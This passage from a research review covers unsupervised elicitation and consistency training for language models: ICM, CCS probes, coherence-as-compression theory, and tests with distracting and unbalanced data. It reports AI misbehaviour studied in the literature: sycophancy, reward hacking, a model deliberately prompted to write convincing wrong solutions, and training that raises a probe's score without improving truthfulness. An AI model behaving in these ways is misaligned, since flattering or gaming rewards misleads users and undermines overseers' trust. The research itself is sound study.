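Accepting some worse labellings helps the search escape poor early choices. With the published settings, a labelling that scores 2 points lower has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Step 4 is necessary because the score penalises contradictions only weakly. When $\alpha$ is 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.80 to 0.88 adds 4.8 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2.

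The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples after fine-tuning on different labels. The last column shows the accuracy of CCS probes on the same tasks.

| Task | Reference labels | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | Gold | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem right? | Gold | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
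| Which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless? | One human rating each | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM scored about 80%, the same as gold labels, while people scored about 60%. Labels with the same number of errors as ICM's, but placed at random, gave worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels do better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. This helps if that understanding is right, but if it includes a misconception, the labels will contain systematic errors, which do the most damage in training.

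The researchers also designed a task to make ICM fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not associate a poem's quality with the sun. ICM can find concepts that are already prominent in the model, but it cannot recover a preference known only to the person asking.

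To test ICM at a larger scale, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained another assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and coding. But the grader was the reward model of a larger Claude, so the test measured how highly that reward model scored the responses, not whether the assistant's factual claims were true.

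### What ICM's success depends on

The TruthfulQA result seems to show that coherence can overcome popular misconceptions. This may be because people have publicly corrected most of the misconceptions in that test, so a large model's pretraining data probably includes the corrections. The 70-billion-parameter Llama roughly matched gold labels on the task, while the 8-billion-parameter one fell moderately short. This fits the idea that ICM brings out knowledge a model already has.

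Some of the result may also come from leaked labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the logical rule for TruthfulQA used the gold labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. For a question with six proposed answers, this leaves only two of the 64 possible labellings, the correct one and its opposite. Recognising one obviously false answer then determines the labels of the other five. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, since accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule.

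Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods worked almost as well as using gold labels. On the chatbot comparisons, showing the model one example with a random label was almost as good as showing it several with gold labels. They also fine-tuned the model on its own first guesses, after changing any that contradicted each other. This nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels for GSM8K and the chatbot comparisons, but not for TruthfulQA. A pretrained model given one of these tasks may mainly need to learn what the task is and what form the answer should take. Even a stray space at the end of the original prompts mattered, because it made the models predict a number instead of a word.

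The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM, even with settings its developers confirmed. On the chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. With all the available training data, which was more than ten times larger for two of the tasks, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points. The simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% when the model kept updating its own labels. The researchers didn't test ICM on the larger sets.

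### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that the model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. A good compression scheme would need fewer bits to store a more probable set, so maximising coherence means choosing the answers with the shortest joint description. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

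Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace and first language of a little-known composer, and gives a probability of 0.4 to Lisbon and Portuguese, 0.3 to Vienna and German, and 0.3 to Vienna and Hungarian. If it answered each question separately, it would choose Vienna (0.6) and Portuguese (0.4), a pair to which it gives zero probability. The most coherent pair is Lisbon and Portuguese, which takes 1.32 bits to describe, compared with 1.74 for either of the others. Choosing that pair removes the contradiction, but if the composer came from Vienna, it also replaces a right answer about the birthplace with a wrong one.

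The theory connects short descriptions to accuracy through a standard kind of bound. Let a set of answers take $K$ bits to describe. Let $a$ be its accuracy on all the questions and $a_N$ its accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen questions with gold labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|a-a_N|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 labelled questions and $\delta=0.05$, the two accuracies differ by at most 10 percentage points if the answers take 100 bits to describe, and by at most 32 points if they take 1,000. A simple set of answers that does well on the labelled questions is therefore likely to do well on the rest. Without labelled questions, the bound gives no guarantee.

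Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining fills this gap, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. This gives it a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before the search begins. They prove that, for this kind of preference for short descriptions, the prior closest to the source of the correct answers gives the best guarantee on accuracy. The guarantee concerns a lower bound in unusually bad cases, and they caution that it doesn't make coherence the best choice in practice. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone can replace training on labels, and support this with an informal argument.

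Whether training for consistency favors the truth then depends on how many bits the true answers take under the prior. Pretraining brings a model close to the source of its training text, which is not always close to the source of correct answers. If most of the text repeats a misconception, the false answer can have the shorter description. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives the example of a chatbot trained mostly on church texts in 1543, which could honestly and consistently reject Copernicus's claim that the earth orbits the sun.

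Qiu and colleagues answer the objection that coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory by arguing that the knowledge in a pretrained model makes most coherent falsehoods require long descriptions. They leave open whether this knowledge is enough to single out the truth. Their argument is convincing for a falsehood that conflicts with many things the model knows, but weaker for an isolated one, such as a bridge's misprinted opening date, which is related to few other facts.

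In their experiments, GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related maths questions, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read each solution alone. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. This is a favourable case for the method, because a false step in related mathematics has many chances to contradict the other solutions. GPT-5 was also prompted to deceive, so it isn't clear that the result would carry over to errors a model makes sincerely.

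They also used coherence to choose a 1-billion-parameter Llama's answers to GSM8K problems. The model repeatedly answered some of the problems again with its other answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires gold labels. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with its own prompts, so the method may have recovered ability that the model already had but didn't show with a poor prompt.

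### Tests that look more like real use

Most of these successes came on the kind of test set that Canavan and colleagues consider too favourable. In their harder tests, they tried CCS, PCA and bootstrapping on Llama 3.1 models. In bootstrapping, a model labels examples, then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. They chose it as a substitute for ICM because it needs less computation. They also tested an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained with gold labels on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

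The first tests added features that might be more prominent to the model than truth. The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, unusual punctuation in one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual verb tense lowered it by less than 2. Cluster normalisation, which had helped in earlier tests with distracting features, made little difference to the effect of mentioning the professor.

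Political leaning, a natural distraction, did more harm. One dataset labels political statements separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When prompts were about factual correctness, almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. A method that finds the most consistent distinction in such data can sort claims by political leaning instead of correctness.

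The second group of tests used unbalanced training data. CCS and PCA did much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance, since normalisation should remove the difference between true and false in either case. In a more realistic task, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the larger Llama, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

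The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. To measure this, the researchers compared how widely the two kinds of scores vary. Let $V_G$ be the variance of the maths scores and $V_X$ the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds. The relative confidence is

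$$\frac{\tfrac12 V_G}{V_X}.$$

It is 0.5 if the method treats opinions exactly like maths solutions, and it approaches 1 if all the opinions get the same middling score. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions alone. A summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct. The method had made a pretrained model resemble the third model in the thought experiment, which states one character's opinions as fact.

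Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which was reliable. The first combines label-free and easy-to-hard training, for example by adding the CCS loss to the loss on the labelled number comparisons. They hoped the easy labels would rule out features such as political leaning. The second combines 128 or 256 different probes, in case some of them track truth even though the most prominent one does not. Combinations of PCA directions avoided the political distraction but failed on a similar test with online comments, where the methods confused sexually explicit comments with toxic ones.

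These results don't cover every way to train for consistency. The researchers didn't run ICM or test fine-tuning, and their mix of school mathematics and political opinions is artificial. But someone using a label-free method on a real problem can't check whether the data contain a stronger feature than truth, so they could miss this kind of failure.

### What gets better and what doesn't

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists seven habits that a truth-seeking model should avoid. They include hiding conceptual confusion, repeating common wisdom, confirmation bias, holding inconsistent beliefs, and adjusting answers to avoid offending anyone. The researchers found usable measures for six of the seven, then trained models to do better on one measure and tested them on the others.

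About half of these tests showed no benefit or a loss. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up conceptual confusion. A version of bootstrapping for free-form answers reduced the tendency to avoid offence, but not the other habits. Training on a different measure or kind of question, including training for consistency, never improved accuracy at forecasting real events, the only measure that used known outcomes. Training on those outcomes did make forecasts more consistent with one another. The work is exploratory, and several of its measures depend on a language model's judgement.

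Research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, shows that the results of consistency training depend heavily on which answers it compares. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to behave the same way whether or not the user suggests a wrong answer. After training, the models followed fewer of the suggestions. Their accuracy on MMLU didn't fall, and it rose slightly for two of the larger Gemma models.

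*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that training methods which reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) made sycophancy worse. When a small and a large Llama labelled identical prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Africa and Mani argue that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is a stable pattern of behaviour, while reward hacking varies more, so the training reduces it.

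The two findings are compatible. A model that always agrees with the user contradicts itself when one prompt includes the user's opinion and another leaves it out, but it can be consistent across paraphrases that all include it. Training the model to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion also wouldn't correct a misconception it repeats regardless of that opinion.

### When agreement stops being a warning

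A reward for agreement can turn unstable errors into self-consistent ones, which makes disagreement a weaker warning to users. The table shows how much this could matter for an invented model answering 1,000 questions before and after such training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 650 |
| Right and unanimous | 540 | 637 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 120 | 329 |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 82% | 66% |

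The model now answers 50 more questions correctly, but a user who trusts only unanimous answers would now accept 329 errors instead of 120. The likelihood ratio of unanimity has fallen from 3 to about 1.04, so unanimity is now almost no evidence that an answer is right.

Real models show signs of this effect, though not from training on agreement alone. In Ding's audit of GPT-4.1, the most consistent model was also the worst calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.41. Its agreement was often close to 100%, so it varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones well.

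*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tests which kinds of training make a model overconfident, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, left its confidence well calibrated. GRPO and DPO made the model overconfident, but a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored the calibration and kept the gains in accuracy. If rewards that don't target confidence can make a model overconfident, a reward for confidence should be at least as likely to.

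A confidence signal can even reverse. Althoubi found that for an 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning mode off and a wrong one with it on. The weights were the same in both modes, so the reversal came from how the model was used, not from further training. A threshold chosen in one mode would have accepted the wrong answers in the other. Using a probe as a reward carries a similar risk, because training can change the activations in ways that raise the probe's score without making the answers more truthful.

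One precaution is to keep a copy of the model from before training and measure agreement among that copy's answers. The copy's answer distribution doesn't change, so its disagreement still indicates which questions the original model was guessing at. Tian and colleagues similarly took all their confidence scores from a fixed Llama 1. Running the copy takes extra computation, and this method still misses errors that the original model always repeated. The copy's disagreement also becomes less relevant as the trained model learns to answer questions that the copy could not.
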